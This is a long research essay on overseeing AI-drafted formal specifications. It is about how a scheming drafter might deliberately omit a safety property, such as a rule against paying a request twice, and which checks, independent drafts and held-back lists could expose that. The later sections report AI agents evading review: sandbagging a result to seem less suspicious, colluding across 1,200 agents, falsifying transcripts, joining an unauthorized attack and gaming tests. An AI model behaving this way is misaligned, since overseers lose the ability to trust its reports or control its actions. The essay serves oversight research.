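This matters most when one agent writes the specification, the code and the proof. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that people review only the specification, after it has passed a series of automatic checks. In one check, a tool injects faults into the agent's code and confirms that the proof fails on every faulty version. An illustrative scorecard for a message router shows all ten faults detected. An agent that omitted the handling of duplicate messages from both its specification and its program would get the same perfect score.

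Hickey includes a check that could help, in which a separate critic writes concrete examples from the original request and the specification has to imply them. This would expose the gap if the request mentions repeated payments or the critic happens to think of them. Hickey also suggests locking the specification while the agent writes the code, which prevents later weakening but doesn't fix a gap that was already there.

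Huang and colleagues run a program on real inputs and alter its outputs instead of its code. This can reveal a gap in the specification even when the program lacks the safeguard. For example, a program that returns the largest number in a list gives 5 for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and one altered output is 100. A specification that requires only a result no smaller than any element accepts 100, so it is too weak.

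For the payment service, a tester could send Ann's request once, let the program pay it once, and then alter the record to show two debits of 10 for that request. The altered record satisfies properties (1) to (4), which shows that they do not rule out paying a request twice. If the owner then adds property (5), the program fails verification, which reveals that it lacks a duplicate check.

This works only if somebody picks that alteration, and it also depends on the input. If the tester sends the request twice, the flawed program pays twice, and the method records the double payment as correct behaviour.

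### Added code and guarantees that hold for no reason

In the early 2000s, Hana Chockler, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi developed coverage checks for model checking, a technique in which a tool explores every state that a model of a system can reach. The checks show which parts of the system a specification constrains. Each check changes one small part, such as the value of a signal in a single state, and tests whether the specification still holds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover that part.

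Suppose the payment program contains a routine that executes certain requests ten times. A coverage tool deletes the routine, or changes ten to nine, and properties (1) to (4) hold in every version. The tool reports that no property depends on what the routine does, and a person can then read the routine and ask what it is for. Nobody has to know about replay attacks beforehand, and the check works even if the drafter also wrote the program.

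Coverage tools also flag a lot of harmless code, since few specifications constrain the wording of error messages or the order in which a program does unrelated things. If the draft covers only a small part of the system, the list of flagged code may be too long for anyone to read carefully. The tenfold payment may not even need a routine to cause it, because a service with no duplicate check executes every request it receives, which leaves no suspicious code to flag.

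Vacuity checks detect a different fault, in which a property holds only because its condition never arises. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the doors unlock" is true of a building whose alarm is disconnected. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM studied such cases in hardware verification in the 1990s. They reported that typically about a fifth of properties passed in this way when engineers first verified a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. A tool detects such a pass by replacing the property's conclusion with something false and verifying the property again. If it still passes, the original result did not depend on the conclusion.

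*Spec-Harness* measures an extreme case in Houdini, an older tool that starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that a verifier refutes. Its specifications passed verification on 94% of the tasks in one Java benchmark and 67% in another, more than any language model achieved. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the preconditions excluded every valid input, so the contract guaranteed nothing about valid inputs. Houdini has no goals, so a procedure that keeps whatever passes can produce such contracts without any intent to omit safety properties.

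In the payment example, vacuity checks would help if the draft included property (5) but undercut it by assuming that each request reaches the service only once. Hickey's check for contradictory preconditions looks for one input that satisfies the preconditions and leads to a result that satisfies the postconditions. Ann's first payment is such an input, so the draft would pass. The owner would have to check property (5) by itself and ask for an example in which a request arrives a second time. The assumption rules out every such example, so the check would fail and reveal the problem.

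Both kinds of check examine something already present, either code that no property constrains or a property that has no effect. They therefore cannot reveal a missing property if the safeguard it would require is also missing from the code.

### Who chooses the faults

Even with a sound program, the result depends on which faults the tester tries. The best evidence comes from *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026), a benchmark of 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects. Models write postconditions for each function, and a set of postconditions counts as complete if it accepts the original function in every test and rejects every faulty version. There are about 24 faulty versions per function on average. Fixed rules produced some of these, for instance by making the function return nothing, and a language model wrote the others by replacing single lines.

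Zhang and Zhai tested sets that looked complete under one kind of fault against the other kind. For GPT-5, between 4% and 19% of these sets were incomplete, depending on the programming language, the kind of fault and the model's input. Averaged over five models, the range was 7% to 31%, although the highest averages include weak models that had produced very few apparently complete sets.

Adding more faults of the same kinds made little difference. GPT-5's share of complete sets was 26.2% with 80% of the faults and 25.5% with all of them. Dropping every fault written by the language model raised the share to 30.9%. A score that levels off as faults are added may therefore show only that more faults of the same kinds would not expose more incomplete sets.

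The location of the faults also matters. Many of the specifications in Ma and colleagues' study left out whole functions, and faults placed only in the functions a specification describes would not expose such omissions.

Such tests cannot check some behaviour at all. Zhang and Zhai excluded 87 of the 297 Python functions they sampled, mostly because of limits in the specification framework or in running the checks. A few of these functions mainly wrote logs or sent email, effects that the framework could not observe. Property (4) of the payment service, which requires a log, could be untestable for the same reason.

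If a scheming drafter supplies the faults, it can leave the duplicate check out of the list of safeguards to remove. The draft again scores four out of four, this time against a correct program. A simple precaution is to generate faults by a mechanical rule, such as disabling each check in the program in turn, so that the drafter cannot leave one out. The overseer still needs to get the program from a source other than the drafter, because the rule can only disable checks that the program contains.

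### Rare cases and random samples

Many of these tests run programs on sample inputs and prove nothing about other inputs, so they miss a fault if no sample triggers it. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) works out how often this happens.

Let *r* be the probability that a randomly chosen case involves the missing rule, and let *N* be the number of independent cases in the sample. Each case fails to involve the rule with probability 1 − *r*. All *N* fail to involve it with probability

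(1 − *r*)^*N*.

| *r* | Chance that 1,000 cases all miss the rule | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 0.001 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | About 3 million |

If one request in a million is a repeat, a sample of a thousand requests will almost certainly include none. A service with the duplicate check and one without it behave identically on such a sample, so no reviewer, however capable, can recover the rule from it.

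Aguilar Martín tested this with board games. A language model wrote the rules of a game as a program, which had to agree with the real game on a sample of random games. The main test used a small chess-like game with one extra rule, that the player with more pieces won if the game reached 100 moves. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of games between competent ones. By the formula, a sample of 40 random games will include no game decided by this rule 36% of the time.

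The model received the rules without this one and wrote 20 programs. Nine matched the real game on their whole sample, and none of those nine samples contained a game that the missing rule had decided. Ten others had such a game in their samples, and the test rejected all ten. The remaining program had an unrelated fault. A game-playing program that relied on the nine accepted versions won about 15 percentage points less often than one that used the real rules.

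The difference between 2.5% and one half is worrying for specifications because the formula takes *r* from ordinary use, whereas a thief can repeat a request on purpose. An omission that rarely shows up in a random sample can still matter every time somebody exploits it. The danger is greater when the omission is deliberate, because the drafter has reason to choose one that ordinary use rarely exposes.

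Choosing test cases well exposes faults far better than adding more random ones. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, built by hand as a worst case, a faulty model agreed with the real game on all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game by a competent player working from the real rules produced four disagreements, enough to reject the model. A targeted search for disagreements found one after examining 17 positions, though in a large game such a search could take impossibly long.

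For the payment service, one tester who tries to get paid twice may be more useful than a million ordinary requests. The tester must be independent of the drafter and want the attack to succeed.

### How complete model-written specifications are

In Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, GPT-5 at best produced complete sets of postconditions for 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. The failure rates overstate omission, because a set also fails if any postcondition in it is wrong. Many sets were wrong for mundane reasons such as misuse of the specification language, which occurred in 54% of a sample of 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

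The share of correct sets that are also complete is a better measure of unintentional omission. It was 53% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude wrote correct sets more often. This may be because weaker claims are easier to get right. When the models had only a plain-language description and no code, which is the closest case to drafting a specification before anyone has built the system, the shares fell to 41% and 25%.

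Working from code alone, Claude wrote complete sets for 39% of the functions under 20 lines but only 8% of those with 40 lines or more. Giving GPT-5 a short guide to the specification language raised its share of correct sets from 52% to 77%, but only slightly more than half of the correct sets were complete, about the same as before. So the omissions don't come mainly from trouble with the notation.

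Zhang and Zhai examined 50 faults that correct sets of postconditions from the two strongest models had failed to detect. In 78% of cases, the postconditions constrained the function's result too loosely, for instance by fixing its type but not its value. In another 16%, they left part of an object's stored data unconstrained. None of the categories is specific to security, so the rates can't show how often a model omits a requirement about something like duplicate requests.

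Huang and colleagues measured the share of impossible outputs that specifications reject. On 232 programs, many of them long, GPT-5.1's specifications rejected 19.6% on average. Only 11% of its attempts passed verification, so the low rejection rate reflects general difficulty with the task as well as omission. Training that rewarded a much smaller model for rejecting more impossible outputs raised its rate from 18.2% to 24.3%. In a separate experiment, removing the requirement that the specification also pass verification raised the rejection rate further, but the resulting specifications usually could not be proved.

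One example shows why a human-written specification isn't a safe standard either. A function searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The dataset's reference specification required a matching item whenever the function returned true, but required nothing when it returned false. It rejected only two of eight wrong results. A model rewarded for matching the reference learned to do slightly better than it, after which further improvement earned no more reward. The model rewarded for rejecting wrong results wrote the full condition, that the function returns true exactly when the list contains the name, which rejected all eight.

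*Spec-Harness* has the largest collection, with 14,936 specifications from six language models and two older tools. All of them had passed verification, but 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the valid results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Newer coding agents do better but still leave a good deal out. Codex, running on gpt-6.1-sol, met that same standard on 60% of the tasks in one benchmark and 25% of those in a harder one. When it could see scores for its drafts while writing, these shares rose to 75% and 41%, measured on tests it had not seen. The standard is fairly lenient, since a specification can meet it and still accept a quarter of the wrong results. Requiring perfect scores lowered the 75% and 41% to 65% and 35%.

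Some honest omissions seem to persist even when a model has evidence of the missing rule. Aguilar Martín gave models example games in which an unstated rule decided the result. The models never wrote the rule into their programs, even after seeing 54 real examples and making repeated corrections. When the written instructions stated the rule, they included it on the first attempt. If specification drafting works similarly, a model might read a year of payment records full of refused duplicates and still omit property (5) because nobody had asked for it in words.

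### From incomplete sets to one missing property

These rates make a deliberate gap harder to recognize, since about half of the otherwise correct drafts from an honest model may let at least one fault through. The reviewer may also face a dozen undetected faults at once, most of them trivial. Working through them all is worthwhile because closing a gap protects the owner whether or not it was deliberate.

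Honest omissions would hide a deliberate one less well than these rates suggest, though. The rates describe whole sets of properties, while the formula for the probability that a drafter is hostile uses *h*, the chance that an honest drafter omits one particular property. A set with five necessary properties is incomplete if any one of them is missing. If an honest drafter omits each with probability 12%, independently of the others, the set is complete with probability 0.88^5, or about 53%, and incomplete almost half the time.

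Using the rate for sets in place of *h* would therefore understate the evidence. An omission rate of 47% multiplies the odds of hostility by about 2, while a rate of 12% multiplies them by about 8. Even the 12% is an average over properties. A strong model asked to specify a payment service might forget duplicates once in a hundred drafts or once in three, and none of these benchmarks measures that rate.

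An overseer could measure directly how common this mistake is by asking for a few hundred specifications of similar services and counting those that allow a request to be executed twice. The drafts should come from models that the overseer has some independent reason to trust. If the suspect model wrote them and deliberately left out the property forbidding duplicate execution each time, the omission would look like a common mistake.

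## Experiments on whether a second, independent draft fills the gap

The owner can use specifications from other models to measure how often honest drafters forget a property or, more directly, to check the first draft against a second. Suppose the second draft contains properties (1), (2), (3) and (5) but not (4). The lists differ in two places. The owner only has to decide whether the service needs a log and a rule against executing a request twice, and doesn't have to think of repeated requests unprompted.

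If both drafts are formal, a tool can compare them even when the wording differs. It tries to derive each property of one draft from the other and, where that fails, looks for a behaviour that one draft accepts and the other rejects, such as executing Ann's request twice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an early project of this kind, in which engineers checked two independent formal specifications against each other before writing the programs.

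If each drafter includes a property with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each draft independently includes the property with probability *p* = 0.8, the chance of missing it is 20% with one draft, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The method depends on how independent the drafters are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the property lies in a blind spot that all the drafters share. All three drafts then miss it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, and no number of extra drafts can bring this below 10%.

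### Programs written separately from one document

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Its supporters predicted large gains in reliability, but those gains depend on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Working from the same requirements and without discussing the project, each student wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more.

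Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis, all of these shared faults occurred in programs from both universities.

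One common fault was in the programs' check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The requirements were clear on this point, so a better document would not have helped.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs were small, the process casual and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind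 the joint failures in their own experiment had looked unrelated. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to their critics' own, had also rejected independence. Knight and John Kelly, one of those critics, both co-wrote the published study (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger argument about independence. They also report in their reply that voting among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, so dependent versions were still well worth having.

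Two drafts of a specification can have different faults that allow the same failure. One draft might omit property (5), while another includes it but assumes that each request reaches the service only once. Both allow the theft from Ann, though their lists of properties look different, so it is safer to compare the behaviours the drafts accept as well as their lists.

### Errors that language models share

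In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
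| Number expected under independence | About 126 | About 115 |

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Many agents computed the circle through three points, but the requirements called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs sometimes failed, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

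Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve models, several of them small or old. About 66% of pairs of programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and the share rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. A request that arrives twice is also an unusual case, so drafters may be more likely to overlook it together than these averages suggest. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model in several ways is unlikely to give an owner independent drafts.

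Models' errors are also correlated outside code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of this agreement. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models had the same developer.

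*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

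Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. For models that answer questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. But in a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. An overseer would do better to compare two drafters' errors on trial specifications than to assume that models from different families err differently.

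All of these studies concern honest errors, where drafters often miss the same property because they lack the same knowledge. If the first drafter leaves out a danger on purpose, a second drafter probably knows of it too, as an opponent in a debate would. So similar knowledge, which makes a second draft less useful against honest gaps, could make it more useful to an overseer against deliberate ones, unless the second drafter has the same hidden goal.

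Additional drafts offer less protection against a drafter that can guess what they will contain, because it has reason to omit a property that they usually omit too. The overseer should therefore use the value of *p* for an unfamiliar property instead of the average. If *p* is 0.3, three honest drafts all miss the property with probability 0.7^3, or 34%.

### Combining drafts without voting

Majority voting suits programs but not lists of properties, because it would discard a property that only one drafter thought of, which may be the one the owner needs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Lucky guesses account for some of that last figure. Still, the owner of a payment service needs only one drafter to mention repeated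 requests.

In *Rubricon* (2026), a study of criteria for grading AI answers, merging five model-written lists improved agreement with human-written lists only modestly, from a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40. The average list grew from 21 criteria to 103 because nobody removed duplicates.

Someone then has to shorten the list, which can remove the missing property again. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model propose criteria for reviewing company acquisitions without seeing the list that senior professionals had written. On four test tasks, the combined proposals covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria. When a program then chose 60 proposals per task without access to the professionals' list, coverage fell to 34.9%. Choosing with access to that list kept coverage at 87.6% within the same limit. This is a strong reason not to let the suspect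 drafter shorten the list for a specification.

Karkehabadi and colleagues also found that new ways of searching the documents, such as going through them clause by clause or following one company across several files, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more proposals in the existing ways added at most 1.5. These figures are provisional because the same model wrote the proposals and judged whether they matched. The result is consistent with the finding about prompt styles, because here the model examined different parts of the evidence. The owner of the payment service could ask one drafter to start from past incidents and another from every operation that changes a balance.

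However drafters are arranged, they cannot recover requirements that their source material gives them no way of knowing. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), a study at a consulting company, every model missed some of the same requirements, apparently because the initial documents contained too little information about them.

### Estimating what every draft missed

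Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the early 1990s, Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection. Two inspectors list faults separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults both missed.

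The same calculation works for drafts. Suppose one contains 30 properties and another 28, with 24 in common. The second draft has 24 of the first draft's 30, or 80%. If it also has 80% of all the necessary properties, there are 28/0.8 of them. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of properties in the drafts and *m* is the number they share. Here it is 30 × 28 / 24 = 35. The two drafts together contain 34 different properties, so about one seems to be missing from both.

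This assumes that every property is equally easy to think of. Suppose instead there are 25 obvious properties, which each drafter includes with probability 95%, and 100 obscure ones, which each includes with probability 5%. The drafts will have about 29 properties each and about 23 in common, much like those in the example. The estimate will be about 36, but the true number is 125. Lionel Briand and colleagues checked such methods against real inspections in 2000 and likewise found that the methods could give estimates well below the true number when there were few inspectors.

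With more than two drafts, an overseer can estimate coverage from the number of properties that appear only once. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains the standard formula, which estimates coverage as 1 − *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of categories observed once. If five drafts have 150 entries between them and six properties appear in only one draft, the estimated coverage is 96%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to judge when further sampling from models has stopped producing new grading criteria. But a high estimate may only mean that more drafts from the same models would add nothing new, and there could still be dangers these models never mention.

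The estimate fails when both drafters deliberately omit the same property. Suppose there is a 36th property, the rule against executing a request twice, and both drafters know it. If both included it, the drafts would have 31 and 29 properties with 25 in common, and the estimate would be 31 × 29 / 25, or about 36. If both leave it out, the estimate is 35. The property is then missing from the estimated total as well as from the drafts, so the owner has no sign that it exists.

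Two copies of one model could produce an even more reassuring result. If they wrote identical lists of 30 properties, the estimated total would be 30 × 30 / 30 = 30, which implies that none are missing. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one justifies stopping only if the overseer has independent grounds to believe that the drafters didn't both withhold properties.

### Properties the overseer holds back

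The overseer can also write a list of properties, keep it private, and measure how much of it the draft contains. Work on grading criteria gives some idea of what to expect from honest models. The best method in *RubricBench* (2026) recovered 53.8% of the human-written criteria, far less than Karkehabadi and colleagues' combined proposals recovered on a different task. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that model-written criteria tend to favour surface features such as length and neglect implicit constraints such as safety boundaries. If model-written specifications show the same tendency, the overseer should score the safety properties separately.

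Suppose a security engineer writes 20 properties for the payment service and the draft includes 18 of them. The draft's measured recall is 90%, though with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. If the 20 are typical of everything the service needs, the draft probably omits about a tenth of the rest too.

A strategic drafter can pass this test by including every property it expects the overseer to know. It might score 20 out of 20 and still omit the property its exploit would violate. An excellent honest drafter would get the same score, so the test measures recall and gives little evidence of loyalty.

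The private list may still deter deliberate omission, provided the drafter can't predict its contents. If the service needs 36 properties and the overseer could pick 20 of them at random, any single omission would have a 56% chance of being on the list. But a danger known only to the drafter has no chance of being listed. Unpublished incidents are a useful source of items because a drafter is less likely to anticipate them than items in a public checklist. Returning a draft with the missing items marked reveals those items, so the overseer needs new ones for the next test.

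The specific properties a draft omits can be more informative than its score. A draft that includes 19 obscure properties but omits a very familiar one deserves a closer look, because honest drafters rarely forget the familiar one.

### A weaker drafter that the overseer trusts

The most capable model for writing the second draft may be the one whose loyalty is in doubt. An overseer might have more reason to trust an older, weaker model, perhaps because it seems incapable of planning an exploit, but that model also has less knowledge.

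Suppose the first drafter has deliberately omitted a property. A trusted weak model includes it with probability *t*. A strong model includes it with probability 0.95 if it is loyal and never if it shares the first drafter's hidden goal, which has probability *g*. The weak model is then the better choice if

*t* > 0.95 × (1 − *g*).

If *t* is 60%, the weak model is better whenever *g* is above about 37%. For a second copy of the suspect model, *g* could be close to 100%, in which case almost any trusted drafter would be better. For a strong model from another developer, *g* may be much lower, although nobody has measured it. If it were 20%, the strong model would have a 76% chance of including the property.

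The value of *t* could be very low for difficult work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models for formal specifications of 164 small programming problems and tested those specifications on correct and incorrect outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced acceptable specifications for 46 problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, for two. Part of the difficulty comes from the formal notation, so a weak drafter might contribute more if the overseer asked it for properties in plain language and had somebody else formalize them.

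An overseer can use both drafts by adding the strong model's properties to the trusted draft. An extra property can only narrow what a specification accepts, so this can't open a gap in the trusted draft, whatever the strong model's motives, as long as the strong model can't delete anything, change a definition or add an assumption. It could still add properties that are too strict, but the owner would probably notice when the service refused legitimate payments. If *t* is 0.6, *g* is 20% and the two drafters' omissions are otherwise independent, the chance that neither includes the property is 0.4 × 0.24, or just under 10%.

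A fairly weak model would probably catch a danger as familiar as repeated payments. If only the strongest models can recognize the danger, *t* is close to zero and the trusted draft adds almost nothing, so the overseer has to find a second strong drafter that doesn't share the first one's goal.

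## Evidence on whether models withhold information on purpose

Whether an overseer should use a weak drafter it trusts or a strong one it doubts depends on how likely the strong one is to leave something out deliberately. No published experiment appears to have measured this by giving a model a reason to omit something from a specification, a test suite or a grading rubric and counting how often it did. The available evidence is indirect and concerns whether models have the abilities that deliberate omission requires, and whether they withhold information in other settings.

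The missing experiment would not be hard to design. A tester could ask one model for 400 specifications of payment services. For half of them, the model would also have a second task that it could complete only if the finished service executed a signed request twice. Suppose property (5) is missing from 20 of the 200 ordinary drafts and from 60 of the 200 drafts with the second task. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so the second task must have caused many of the omissions. But about 20 of the 60 would probably have happened anyway, and nothing in the drafts distinguishes them from the other 40, so even an experiment that proved deliberate omission could not show whether the omission in any one draft was deliberate.

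### Knowing the property and finding the exploit

The strongest models very probably have enough security knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, rates the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Replay attacks are simple by comparison. But the rating mainly concerns existing software, while a drafter may have to foresee an exploit in a system nobody has built.

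Models can also recognise a gap in a written standard that they have just exploited, and can usually close it when asked. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) gave several models creative writing and coding tasks with flawed rubrics or specifications, and the models exploited the flaws in 50% to 70% of cases. Gallego then had each model criticise its response and rewrite the standard to remove the flaw, which reduced exploitation by over 90%.

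In a test closer to a formal exploit, Ma and colleagues gave an agent a specification, the code repository and the verifier, and had it write programs that might pass verification without doing the job properly. The agent submitted twenty candidates. One that passed was a correct solution written in an unexpected way, but others led to changes in the specification. For example, the revised specification gives the program a permission that the first removal of an item uses up, so a second removal fails verification. Property (5) applies the same idea to payments.

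That agent had instructions to attack and could check each attempt with the verifier. A model that is only drafting a specification may not look for exploits, and strong models still omit properties by mistake. But models seem largely capable of leaving a gap on purpose.

### Predicting what a reviewer will miss

Models sometimes adjust their work to avoid suspicion. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card (the developer's report on its tests) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task. The model trained unfairly accurate predictors but concluded that a perfect result would attract attention. It then submitted a predictor with an error of 0.89 instead of nearly zero, "so as to appear less suspicious".

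METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. About 25 involved deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. The report also cites another case, in which an agent thinking about human review widened a confidence interval to make a cheated result look plausible. The counts cover only known incidents, so they do not show how often models deceive people in ordinary work.

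Other agents predicted their reviewers badly. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in.

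The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the computed flags would have worked. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to disguise what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results, all of which looked like small tests. METR could not rule out more sophisticated tampering that it had missed.

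The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, although a scorer with full access to the transcripts could have read that too. They overestimated one form of review and apparently ignored another. A drafter with the same habits might include property (5) because it expected a check that nobody would carry out, or omit it and get caught by someone reading its reasoning.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, found 132 cases in which agents submitted a bypass instead of a proper solution, and none earned any reward. One agent had to write a validator for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. After a lot of honest work on the rest of the task, it wrote a validator that looked genuine but rejected only the invalid examples in the visible tests. The benchmark rebuilt the tests from the specification before scoring, so the validator's stored answers no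 longer matched.

A reviewer of specifications may be easier to predict. The automated judges in Fox and colleagues' clinical-notes study missed most omissions, so a drafter with little information about similar reviewers could still predict that they would probably miss an omission.

### Acting consistently over time

A model that deliberately omits a safety property from a specification may be able to exploit the gap only in a later conversation, where it has no memory of the first. A later copy of the model would have to rediscover the plan, or the drafter would have to pass it on.

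The ExploitGym agents worked together for several days, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files. One coordinator issued hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that others could learn about the scorer. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over 90% soon joined the attack.

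This incident is a reason not to use a second copy of the suspect model as an independent drafter. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. However, their plans depended on a large written record, which also helped METR reconstruct what had happened, and their shared goal was to pass the benchmark they were working on. The incident provides no evidence that a model will keep a hidden goal from one job to the next, or leave a gap in a specification for a copy that has not started yet.

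### Weakening a specification to pass a check

Models do weaken formal statements in ways that help them pass. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) defines gaming for a model that translates a problem from ordinary language into logic and then proves the conclusion. The translation counts as gaming if it contains an error that lets the proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed. The error could be an invented assumption or a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. The definition deliberately ignores intent, so it also covers ordinary mistakes that happen to help.

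*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical theorems written in the verification language Dafny, has a validator that rejects solutions with altered preconditions, weakened postconditions or facts assumed without proof. Its developers had seen an earlier benchmark's evaluation scripts let such changes through. A solution may add postconditions, because the original theorem still follows from the stronger one. These checks work because the validator can compare the solution with the original theorem. If the drafter leaves property (5) out of the first version of the payment service's specification, there is no stronger original to compare it with.

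A model can also pass a check by relying on another model's work. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model wrote a formal rule for who could join a clinical trial, and another had to write a program from its own reading of the criteria. A verifier then checked whether the rule and the program agreed. In one case the second model found no numerical limits in the text, so its program called the first model's rule, which made verification trivial. An audit of every apparent agreement, across four arrangements of models, flagged only this case. Removing it lowered the agreement rate in that arrangement from 14.3% to 13.2%. The model wrote in a code comment that it had found no limits, so this looks more like a way to finish the task than an attempt to hide anything.

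Often the most likely explanation is that the model could not do better. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny programs and specifications. In 60 cases the specification was weaker than the reference, in 51 the verifier could not prove it, and in just four it was trivial. The paper attributes the failures overwhelmingly to weak specifications rather than cheating.

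### Shortcuts and plans

In these cases, the model benefits when the check passes. A model that weakens a postcondition gets its proof accepted and gains nothing further from the weakness. A deliberate omission benefits the model only after somebody has built the system.

This difference suggests a test. A model that omits property (5) when it must also write a payment program and prove it correct may be doing so only to save work. If it still omits the property when someone else will write the program and a shorter specification earns no reward, that explanation becomes less plausible, though the model might still have forgotten the property.

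Researchers can detect some shortcuts with near certainty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 runs of programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. No correct program could pass all five tests, so an agent had cheated if it edited the test file or made its program pass the contradictory test. In some runs, the agent saw a notice that a human auditor would review every file change it made.

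An experiment on omissions could use the same notice. If the model included property (5) more often when it expected a review by a payment-security expert, that would suggest either strategic omission or extra care under review. To tell these apart, the tester could check whether the increase was much larger for the property that blocked the model's second task than for other properties of similar difficulty. Even so, a missing property would not prove cheating the way an edited test file does.

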